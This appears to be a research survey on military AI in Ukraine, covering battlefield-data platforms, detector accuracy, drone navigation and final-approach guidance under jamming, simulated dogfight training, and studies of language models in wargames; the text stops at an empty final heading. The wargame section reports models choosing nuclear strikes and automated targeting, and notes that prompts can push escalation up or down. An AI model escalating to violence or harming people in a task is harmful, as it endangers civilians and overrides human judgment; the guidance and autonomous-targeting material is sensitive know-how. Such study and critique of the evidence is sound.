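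The Dataroom focuses on finding and intercepting Shaheds. In January the Ukrainian commander Oleksandr Syrskyi said Russia could produce more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. Ukraine wanted interceptors that could find that many targets without constant human control. The data consists of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, taken by various sensors in different weather and at different times of day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

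Shahed drones are also a sensible place to start because they are easier to label than most targets. A Shahed has a distinctive shape, usually appears against the sky and carries no passengers. Mistaking a bird for a Shahed may waste an interceptor, which is a less serious error than mistaking a farmer for a soldier and possibly helping to kill him.

On March 12 the cabinet approved an experimental project that lets partners train drone models on battlefield data through a ministry platform, without direct access to sensitive databases, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that allies and foreign companies had been asking for such access. In April Ukraine agreed to give German partners data from DELTA and other systems. In August the ministry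 announced that the first Ukrainian defense companies had signed licenses for Avengers Labs.

Britain followed on August 24, when the two countries' leaders signed an agreement in Kyiv. A month later the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for drones that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. By then more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs, and three products tested there were in use at the front, RBC-Ukraine reported in *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*.

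The new element of Ukraine's arrangement with Britain was access to the Avengers Labs platform itself. Officials in London described the arrangement as the first time Ukraine had opened its wartime data to another government. That claim is hard to reconcile with the German agreement described in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). Livingstone also notes that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before.

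In November Denmark signed a letter of intent that includes access to Avengers Labs (Singsit, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*, 2026). The same month, the ministry announced that it would merge the Dataroom and Avengers Labs. By then, the more than 130 companies in the Dataroom had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026).

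### Training on footage that stays in Ukraine

A company that wants to use Avengers Labs applies to the ministry and, if approved, signs a license. The company's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and it must not own businesses there, operate in occupied territory or be under Ukrainian or international sanctions. Cabinet Resolution No. 310, adopted in March, sets out the full terms.

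Developers then send their training and testing code to the platform, which runs the code on the data. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers can't copy or extract the footage. The platform follows security guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outside firms audit it every year. For the British companies, Ukraine also anonymizes the data and delays its release to avoid endangering soldiers who are still fighting.

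The closed platform protects the video files well, but it gives much weaker protection to what a model has learned from them. A trained model has to leave the platform to be useful in a drone, and its weights depend on the footage. Researchers have recovered individual training examples from some kinds of models. A company could also run the trained model on its own drone video and use the output as labels for training another model. Компьютерное Обозрение therefore goes too far in concluding that foreign developers can train models without any risk of leaking sensitive information.

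The arrangement has drawbacks for the developers too. In the MSTAR radar experiments, researchers could discover that networks were recognizing the ground around a vehicle only because they were able to inspect and alter the images. A company that just submits code and receives scores would have trouble finding a similar flaw. Partners also see the data after a delay, the length of which is not public, so they miss the newest Russian modifications.

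Sharing one dataset among many companies also spreads its errors. If the labels systematically confuse two types of vehicle, products from thirty companies may make the same mistake, and an operator who checks one product against another will see them agree and may miss the error. Poisoned examples would spread just as widely. But correcting the shared labels benefits every company that retrains.

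### What "70 percent of all enemy targets" could mean

The ministry's 70 percent figure is the recall of a detection system that was trained on the Avengers Labs data and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The figure's meaning depends on how the ministry counted, which it did not explain in the announcement.

A tank that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames. If a detector has a 1 percent chance of recognizing the tank in each frame, independently of the others, it has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of detecting it at least once. The true chance would be lower because real errors are not independent, since a tank behind a tree is hidden for many frames in a row. Still, detecting 70 percent of tanks at least once is much easier than detecting tanks in 70 percent of the frames that show them.

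To get the total, the ministry could have run the system on labeled test footage or compared the system's alerts with the targets that operators marked on DELTA. Either way, the total leaves out targets that people overlooked.

An overall figure can also conceal large differences between conditions. These numbers are invented:

| Targets | Number | Recall | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the open | 500 | 90% | 450 |
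| Vehicles under trees or nets | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| Infantry by day | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Infantry at night | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |

If half of the vehicles in the open moved under the trees, overall recall would fall to 59 percent with the same detector. A similar drop could happen every spring when the leaves come out. The ministry says only that the system works by day and by night. In 2024 the system's developers were trying to improve recognition of equipment hidden in forests, so this was evidently a weak point at the time.

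With this much video, even rare false alarms can add up quickly. According to CEPA, the ministry says that DELTA's detection system supports the targeting of more than 2,000 Russian assets a day, or about 60,000 a month. If these are all correct detections and each of the 100,000 monthly streams lasts an hour, one false alert per hour of video (one bad frame in 108,000) would produce 100,000 false alerts a month, and about 38 percent of all alerts would be correct. With one false alert every ten hours, 86 percent would be correct. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, and its figures are compatible with either result.

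Detection counts are hard to compare. Avengers reportedly found 12,000 targets a week in 2024, but UNITED24 Media wrote in 2026 that the tool covered about 50,000 streams and helped detect "thousands" of potential targets a month. The sources may be counting different things, such as alerts, separate vehicles or targets that an operator confirmed.

The published list of targets has no class for civilians or for Ukrainian soldiers or vehicles, though the ministry may use such labels internally. If it doesn't, the detector can still learn to ignore civilians from frames that show them without a bounding box. But a person seen from high above fills only a few pixels, and a civilian may look exactly like a soldier. Telling a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one can be just as difficult, because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks. Operators probably tell them apart using DELTA's map, which shows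 where each side's forces are.

How much these gaps matter depends on what happens after an alert. Myronenko said that the AI detects a target and recommends an attack, and that the operator decides. But the ministry's August announcement describes two common uses of models trained on the data. In one, the operator picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In the other, the drone enters a designated area, finds a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Depending on what that logic permits, the drone could attack a falsely detected target before anyone has checked it. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight.

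### How the footage is selected

The dataset is a sample of the war, shaped by several choices made before training begins. Drones fly where units are fighting, so quiet villages behind the front appear less often than contested tree lines. Operators point the camera at whatever seems military. From this video, the ministry adds material with "practical value in combat conditions" to the dataset, and Myronenko said that data with direct operational relevance gets priority.

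Since 2024, Ukraine's points system has rewarded drone units for submitting video of confirmed hits. Units can exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Points vary by target, and the government adjusts them as its priorities change. A unit therefore has good reason to film a vehicle clearly, keep the camera on it until it burns and submit the video. A flight that ends without a hit earns nothing under this rule. The ministry says DELTA now records more than 6,600 hit targets a day.

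Saving footage of hits more often than footage of aborted approaches could skew the training data. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews approach 1,000 possible targets, hit 700 and break off from 300, including 50 where they realize that the people below are civilians. If 90 percent of the hits and 10 percent of the aborted approaches reach the archive, it will contain 630 hits and 30 aborted approaches, five of them involving civilians. The share of cases in which crews recognized civilians would fall from 5 percent of all approaches to less than 1 percent of those in the archive. The archive would then be short of the same kind of negative examples that the Israeli army lacked in 2021.

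It is unclear how far this has happened in Ukraine. The ministry's preference for operationally useful data is documented, and its published list does not include civilians. These facts and the points system suggest that civilians and aborted strikes are rare in the dataset. That inference could be wrong, because the points reward video of hits, while much of the training data may come from reconnaissance drones that stream whether or not anyone fires. The ministry could settle the question by publishing the number of frames in each class, including frames with no target.

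The points system has rewarded captures as well as kills, and in 2025 a capture earned several times as many points as a kill, so crews have a reason to film surrenders. However, a detector with the single label "infantry" would mark a soldier who is advancing, one who is badly wounded and one who has raised his hands in the same way, although the law of war forbids attacking the last two. Surrender also unfolds over time, as a soldier drops his weapon and perhaps follows the drone, so single frames may not be enough to recognize it. UNITED24 Media mentions that the dataset includes footage of soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving to avoid a drone. A model trained on such scenes might get better at following people who flee without learning when an attack has to stop.

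### Why combat data ages

Russian crews weld cages and improvised armor onto their tanks and cover them with camouflage. These additions change a tank's shape and often its heat signature. CEPA notes that a model trained on older images may no longer recognize the vehicle as a tank. New drones and new versions of the Shahed cause a similar problem.

The pace of change makes this worse. Executives in Ukraine's defense industry told CSIS in 2024 that Russian forces had once needed a month or more to respond to a Ukrainian innovation and now sometimes needed only two or three days. Labeling data, retraining a model and delivering it to thousands of drones can easily take longer.

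Adding new frames doesn't automatically solve the problem. If the 5 million frames had accumulated evenly over four years, only about 6 percent would come from the latest three months, and ordinary training would fit the network mostly to earlier versions of the vehicles. To give the recent frames half the weight, engineers would have to use each one 15 times as often as an older frame. The network might then memorize those few scenes, so it would be better to collect more new frames.

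Old footage remains partly useful because the landscape and the hulls of most tanks change slowly and the seasons repeat. Pictures from last winter will be useful again next winter. Shanahan's six-month estimate for Maven's algorithms applied to the trained models, not to each image. A team can retrain on a mixture of old and new footage, as long as someone keeps supplying new material.

### Whether the data works in other wars

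Models trained on Ukrainian footage should transfer most easily where the object stays the same. A Shahed has the same shape over the Persian Gulf as over Kyiv, and many armies use the Soviet-designed tanks common in the footage. But the surroundings may differ in important ways, such as hot ground, which can reduce the contrast of a thermal image. Ukraine also closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so its wartime footage of the sky should contain hardly any airliners or private planes. An interceptor trained on that footage would need additional data before being used near a working airport.

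The gaps would be much larger for a war in the western Pacific. The Ukrainian archive can contain few Chinese vehicles, little jungle and no fleets of modern landing ships. Accuracy fell sharply on new terrain in Shaya's radar tests, which is a reason to test any model in the new setting before using it there.

The first British project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fiber-optic cables into a sensor. According to the UK government, the sensor protects British military bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". The project tests how well training on war data transfers, because both the vibrations in British soil and the people who cause them will differ from those at the front. A model may recognize footsteps in both places, but it can't learn from war data to tell a protester from a spy, and the two call for very different responses.

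Britain is also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions", according to a defense source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). No published test shows how well a model trained on Avengers Labs data performs outside Ukraine.

### What the data is worth

Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister who opened the data to allies in March, said that Ukraine's battlefield data was "unmatched anywhere else in the world". CEPA likewise says that no laboratory, simulation or peacetime exercise can replace it. The exchange is meant to give partners realistic training data and to give Ukraine better models and, in the British case, help from universities and technology companies.

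Steckler and Winter-Levy develop this argument furthest. They say Ukraine has data that even the leading AI powers need and can't easily produce. The United States has better models but lacks good military data. Its warships generate about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy keeps only a tiny fraction. American and Israeli combat footage comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against much weaker opponents, while Ukraine's shows a conventional war between two large armies with widespread use of drones.

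The ban on downloads also strengthens Ukraine's bargaining position. Once a country hands over its data, it can no longer sell the recipient access to it. Ukraine keeps the footage, updates it and can withdraw permission, so a partner that leaves loses the new material its models need to stay current. The aging of the data is a technical weakness, but it helps Ukraine commercially while the war continues. After a ceasefire, there would be less new footage, and the archive would slowly lose its value.

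Steckler and Winter-Levy also acknowledge that synthetic data is improving quickly and that partners may invest in alternatives if Kyiv restricts access too much. They don't expect this to eliminate Ukraine's advantage soon.

In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the labeling company in Virginia, began offering an alternative, its own collection drawn from more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage. The labels cover aerial objects, vehicles and activity on the ground. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can buy access, DefenseScoop reports. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, would not say where the footage came from. A buyer worried about poisoned or badly selected data would want to know which units filmed it and why those recordings were available.

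The half million hours can't be compared directly with the ministry's 5 million frames. At 30 frames a second, they would contain 54 billion frames, about 10,000 times as many and far too many for people to have drawn boxes on by hand. The labels may cover selected frames or whole clips, or software may have produced most of them. Kant also said that the footage includes "every weather condition, every terrain type". It may well include all those found along the front in Ukraine, but there are no deserts or tropical forests there. The collection's existence weakens the claim that access to such footage depends on the Ukrainian government.

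Russia probably also has a large archive of combat video, because its drones film the same front from the other side. That footage would show Ukrainian positions and vehicles, including the tanks and artillery that Ukraine received from NATO countries. Both armies use AI to identify targets in images, according to The Japan Times (2024), and the Russian military has promoted the use of AI in the Lancet, a strike drone that has destroyed many Ukrainian armored vehicles. Much less is public about how Russia stores and labels its video. If Russia trains detectors on it, those detectors may recognize Western equipment better than the models that Ukraine's allies train at Avengers Labs, where the footage shows mostly Russian vehicles.

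## Navigation and final-approach guidance without radio or satellite signals, 2022–2026

A drone that can find a tank on video still needs guidance to reach it. Small attack drones usually depend on a pilot who watches the camera feed and steers by radio, and long-range drones usually calculate their position from satellite signals. A jammer can block both the radio link and the satellite signals by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. Spoofing sends false satellite signals that make the drone miscalculate its position.

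CSIS reports that Russian forces protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that reach some 200 to 300 meters, and use larger equipment to disrupt wider areas. A long-range drone flying into Russia has to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border. Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck going 40 kilometers an hour moves 22 to 33 meters.

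Two learned functions can guide a drone without radio or satellite signals. Visual navigation takes it to the right area, and final-approach guidance steers it over the last stretch to a target that an operator has chosen. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists both among the narrow, predictable tasks that machine learning can perform with modest computing power, which helps explain why they reached the front early.

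Better satellite equipment may also help against jamming. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attribute this to satellite-related upgrades, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

### Matching the ground to a map

The simplest form of visual navigation estimates the drone's movement from one camera frame to the next and adds up the steps. It needs no map, but its errors accumulate. *LSVL* (Kinnari, Renzulli and colleagues, 2022) assumed a typical error of 5 percent of the distance flown. At that rate, a drone could be 5 kilometers off course after 100 kilometers if the errors didn't cancel out.

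Matching a drone's camera images to a stored satellite map corrects drift in its estimated position. Software first retrieves the parts of the map that look most like the camera image, then aligns the details. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) develops this two-step method further. An industry representative told CSIS that some Ukrainian long-range drones compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. Ukrainian officials refused to comment on the technology.

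The network that compares the images needs different training data from a detector. It has to recognize one place under snow and in summer, and distinguish it from similar places elsewhere. Nobody has to draw boxes or name objects, because the coordinates already show which pictures belong together. Kinnari and colleagues trained their network on satellite images of nine regions in Finland, with four to 15 images of each region from different dates. The network turned each picture into a short list of numbers, and training compared three pictures at a time:

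loss = max(0, d(same place) − d(different place) + 0.2)

Here d is the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose a winter picture of a field is 0.5 from a summer picture of the same field and 0.6 from a picture of another field. The loss is then 0.1, and it reaches zero only when the picture of the other field is at least 0.2 farther away than the summer picture.

Satellite images show the ground from directly above, whereas drones often film at an angle, so developers also collect drone footage with exact positions. The benchmark in *SatFix* (2026) contains 83,160 drone frames from 1,540 locations, with separate locations for training and testing. Combat footage could add many more frames, but jamming may have corrupted the satellite-derived position stored with each one. A network trained on frames with corrupted positions would learn to match images to the wrong places.

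### Snow, forest and ruins

Official maps often show only one season. For example, all the Bavarian aerial survey photographs used in *GOOSELoc* (2026) date from June to August. A drone flying in January would have to match snow to summer meadows. This kind of covariate shift also causes problems for detectors.

Kinnari and colleagues tested their method with a summer map on eight flights in Sweden, made in October, November, January and April. The software started with no information about where the drone was within an area of 100 square kilometers. Six versions of the network found the position on every flight after about 1.2 to 2.2 kilometers of flying, with average errors between 12.6 and 18.3 meters.

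Two older methods failed. One, which relied on recognizing buildings, never settled on a position. The other settled on a position in five of the eight flights but was wrong by 4.1 kilometers on average. The second failure is more dangerous in a weapon because a drone can return or abort when its software reports high uncertainty, but a wrong position reported with low uncertainty sends it to the wrong place.

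The successful results come from only two areas of peaceful countryside, and the team simulated the motion and compass readings. In a further test aboard a real drone, some errors appeared over ground that was very uniform in color.

Seasons affect some methods more than others. *FoMo* (2026) tested robots in a forest in Quebec, using maps of three-dimensional shapes. The position error stayed at about 5 percent after a storm left 40 centimeters of fresh snow, but matching a September recording to a January map failed. In *One year in a forest* (2026), the best of five methods worked with summer, autumn and winter maps, although its error exceeded 2 percent in two winter cases. Snow probably changes the shape of a forest less than its color, so a drone that compares photographs may do worse.

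Featureless ground causes errors in any season. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found larger errors in a drone's estimated heading around a river, where the image has little texture, and reported problems in areas that look alike.

Shelling changes the ground, so a drone's camera images may no longer match its map. The closest published measurements of this problem come from natural disasters. In *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026) simulated drones flying from an unknown position to a known goal. In one set of tests, the map was typically a few years older than the camera images. In the other, the map showed the area before a disaster and the camera images showed it afterwards. The table gives the share of flights that reached the goal.

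| Method | Older map | Map from before a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps many possible positions | 91% | 60% |
| Steering learned by trial and error (better of two versions) | 76% | 36% |
| Commits to one position | 51% | 8% |

The most successful method starts with many guesses of the drone's position, spread over the map. With each new picture, it gives more weight to the guesses where the map resembles the picture, and the drone flies toward the goal from the weighted average. The method in the bottom row plans its route from a single estimate. When a landmark has disappeared, a false match can shift that estimate, and the software has no other position to compare it with.

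Gao and colleagues prove that success depends on how much worse the map fits the camera image at a false position than at the true one. If each picture fits the true position 1.5 times as well as a false one, ten independent pictures favor the true position by about 58 to 1. If destruction lowers the factor to 1.1, ten pictures favor the true position by only 2.6 to 1, and the software needs more than 40 to reach 58 to 1. If the factor falls below 1, additional pictures favor the false position.

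A detour to look for landmarks helps only if it passes over ground where the correct position is easier to distinguish from similar-looking ones. In these tests, adding such detours didn't raise the success rate. Over uniform forest, the position estimates kept clustering at wrong places that looked like the right one.

The drop from 91 to 60 percent can't all be due to destruction, because the first set of tests used aerial photographs of Switzerland and the second used satellite images of other places. The simulated camera also pointed straight down from a fixed height, without tilt or motion blur. An army can reduce the problem by updating its maps, but it would have to update them again after each bombardment.

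None of these studies measures navigation at night or through smoke. Most satellite maps show the ground in daylight, while a thermal camera at night records differences in temperature, so the two images may share few features. Drifting smoke hides the ground for a shorter time, and estimating movement from frame to frame can bridge a brief gap.

### Following a target the operator chose

Final-approach guidance begins once the target is in view and the operator has confirmed it. A program called a tracker stores the target's appearance, looks for the best match in the next video frame and moves a box on the image to that spot. Flight software steers toward the box, so the drone can continue when the radio link breaks.

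A tracker learns from unbroken video in which a box follows one object from frame to frame. The label identifies the object as the same one as before, without giving its type. Scattered labeled frames, which suit a detector such as Avengers, are less useful because the tracker has to learn how an object's appearance changes as it turns, comes closer or passes behind a tree. It can then follow a type of vehicle that was missing from its training data, which helps because Russian crews keep modifying theirs. But a basic tracker doesn't check what it is following, so it will follow a civilian van if the operator marks one by mistake.

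Trackers can also switch objects. If smoke hides a truck for a second while a similar truck passes, the tracker may follow the second truck. Tracking can also fail more gradually, because many trackers keep updating the target's stored appearance as the drone approaches. If the box around the target slips and takes in part of a wall, the wall becomes part of the stored appearance, and the next match may slip further. CSIS gives no figures for how often either failure happens in Ukraine.

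The distance at which a system can recognize and lock on to a target has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat and up to 2 kilometers in the best conditions, according to CSIS. This lets a drone lock on before it comes within range of a portable jammer. But in an image 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree view, a 7-meter tank is only about eight pixels long at 1 kilometer, compared with 26 at 300 meters. Zooming in helps, but fog, rain, snow and darkness can still hide the few details that distinguish the target from its surroundings.

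### The published hit rates

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, got the figures from interviews, and several people from Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed that they were correct. These people were in a position to know, but some of the companies sell such systems. The study doesn't give the number of flights behind the figures. It also defines success generously, since a strike only has to land within a "reasonable radius", close enough to hit a tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point.

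The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the guidance from the pilot's skill. CSIS reports elsewhere that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. If the best units received the guidance first, a fair comparison might be 40 percent without it and 75 percent with it, less than a doubling. The figures also don't account for differences in targets, weather or jamming.

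The two rates may not count the same flights either. For example, if 100 drones without guidance take off, 50 reach the target area and 15 hit, the hit rate is 15 percent of launches but 30 percent of approaches. If guidance raises the rate to 75 percent of approaches, about 38 of every 100 launched drones will hit, which is two and a half times as many as before, not five times. CSIS also reports that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which suggests that the high rate does apply to launches. That estimate may come from the same interviewees, though.

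Final-approach guidance very likely helps, because it works in the final seconds, when jamming, low flight and delayed video hinder a pilot most. How much it helps is much less certain. A unit could measure this by randomly assigning guided and unguided drones to the same pilots and types of target.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-assisted guidance, out of nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The outlet expected "killing power" to increase at least twelve-fold. But if the total stayed at 2 million, and hit rates were 15 percent without AI guidance and 75 percent with it, the number of hits would only triple.

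Russia has developed similar systems since 2023. On December 2, 2026, it struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia has recently launched dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, although they are more effective at night. Analysts believe it is doing this to train and calibrate autonomous systems. This is plausible because cameras record more detail by day, but a drone that explodes on arrival provides training data only if it transmits its recordings first.

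### What simulation adds to combat data

A simulator can produce training flights without losing any drones. It can also show what would have happened if a pilot had turned right instead of left, which combat video cannot. Reinforcement learning needs both the flights and the untried alternatives, because the program being trained, called an agent, learns by trying actions and gradually shifting toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that real flights supply too little of this experience because they are expensive and often classified. The more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons resemble real ones, the more of the agent's training carries over to real flight.

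Synthetic images offer similar advantages for training detectors, trackers and map-matching systems. Software can place a tank in smoke at night and label it exactly. But like the simulated radar images of vehicles, these images may lack details that combat footage would show. Developers can also combine real and synthetic data by altering real images. For example, Kinnari and colleagues added blur and noise to their satellite images and changed the brightness and colors. Such changes can simulate a poor camera or different light, but not the damage shelling does to a village.

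### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE), which began in 2019, used dogfights, in which fighter pilots maneuver within sight of each other, to test how well simulated training carries over to a real aircraft. For the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 competition, teams tested their agents in a detailed F-16 simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) lists opponents that ranged from a program that behaved like a cruise missile to other teams' agents and expert human pilots. The winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in the simulator.

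In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), program manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

In 2023 the X-62A, flown by an AI agent, fought mock dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the agent but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, but that total does not show how many of the changes corrected the agents' behavior.

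Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes one such correction. The company, one of the four developers, trained its agents in millions of simulated dogfights a day, in a league where the best agents faced ever stronger opponents. In early flights, test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added this rule to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. The problem may have come from the reward rather than the simulator's physics, because training that rewards kills will favor a fast approach unless it also penalizes the danger.

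Neither Kohler nor Shield AI gives the number of dogfights the agents won. The tests also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents or "contested environments" such as jamming. The agents therefore did not have to work out where things were from a poor image, a problem that defeats many camera-guided drones. In its follow-on project, AI Reinforcements, DARPA plans to train groups of agents with incomplete and uncertain information.

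Lockheed Martin tested another agent, designed to evade missiles, on the X-62A, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The agent trained on billions of simulated missions, and students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew it through more than 100 test points. Engineers used the flight results to correct the simulation and loaded new versions onto the aircraft within hours. Lockheed Martin claims that the tests demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but the published account doesn't include how often the agent evaded the missile. The Air Force also plans to add a radar to the X-62A so it can test agents on real sensor readings.

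## Language models in wargames and the question of escalation, 2024–2026

The navigation and targeting models described so far act on one target or one aircraft at a time, but a commander may apply advice from a language model in a decision-support system to a whole crisis. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models in simulated conflicts to measure how readily they escalate, or move to a more forceful level of conflict.

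These studies tested general models that had not been trained on battlefield data, mostly the versions that companies offer to the public. The results describe how a language model behaves when a military first adopts it, before the military adds its own records. They also become outdated quickly, and none of the studies covers the newest models.

### Simulated nations and human experts

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game that two later studies adapted. Copies of a single language model lead eight invented nations, some of which want to change the world order and others to preserve it. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation can send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranges from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then summarizes the consequences.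 In the prompts, the researchers told the models that their actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

The team scored every action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they are, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation that took one de-escalating action, one posturing action and one non-violent escalation in a day scored 14. It takes two de-escalating actions to cancel one act of posturing and 30 to cancel a nuclear attack, so a positive score doesn't prove that a nation did more to raise tension than to lower it. Differences between models and changes over time are more informative.

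Average scores were higher at the end of the games than at the start for all five models, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the team found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21 percent of its actions in the scenario without an initial conflict. Because the eight nations together take about 570 actions in a two-week game, this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game.

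The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had gone through pretraining but not the later training in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. About 7 percent of its actions, some 20 per game, were nuclear attacks, and it once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which simulated whole teams. In the game, a US carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, players recommend rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews, and players choose how to respond. None of the 21 possible actions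 is nuclear.

GPT-3.5 and the experts showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Models made more aggressive choices when they first wrote out a discussion among the team members than when they stated the team's decision directly. Writing out the discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level of aggression and took GPT-4o above it.

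The discussions were poor imitations of real ones, since the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. A planner using one of these models would probably have got much the same prediction for a hawkish enemy cabinet as for a cautious one.

Instructions could also have unwanted effects. The briefing listed three presidential priorities: protect US service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on the Chinese boats more often with this list in the prompt than without it. The model may still have been following the list, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last.

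In both games the models chose from a list of options. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, instead let five models write their own recommendations and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five models' answers varied far more than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Answers varied less when the prompt asked for a response to a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense.

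### Lowering the escalation score

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) assume that the US government will use such models and look for ways a user without technical training could restrain them. They reran Rivera and colleagues' game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, in the scenario without an initial conflict. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and added short texts to the prompt. Each row of the table averages ten games.

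| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation, about 50 words | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to consider de-escalation reduced escalation much more than giving it facts about escalation did. With that instruction, the average number of nuclear attacks per nation fell from 0.08 to zero. Escalation scores still rose over the 14 days, but on the last day they were about 40 percent lower than without the instruction.

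Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely answer more likely, so it helps only if that answer is not to use force. If an option has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. For a model that chooses restraint 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent of the time at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of attack to about 1 percent. If attack starts at 60 percent, the same change raises it to 69 percent. These examples are simplified, because temperature applies to each word and not to whole actions.

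Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its starting escalation score was 6.37, below GPT-4's 9.78 and far below GPT-3.5's 20.87 in the same scenario, so the methods may work less well on a model that escalates strongly. The study also measured only escalation, not whether nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave in to every demand could have scored very well.

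They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that. The experiment does show that a sentence or two in the prompt can halve the score, and a user who wanted aggressive options could presumably raise it just as easily.

### Two models in a nuclear crisis

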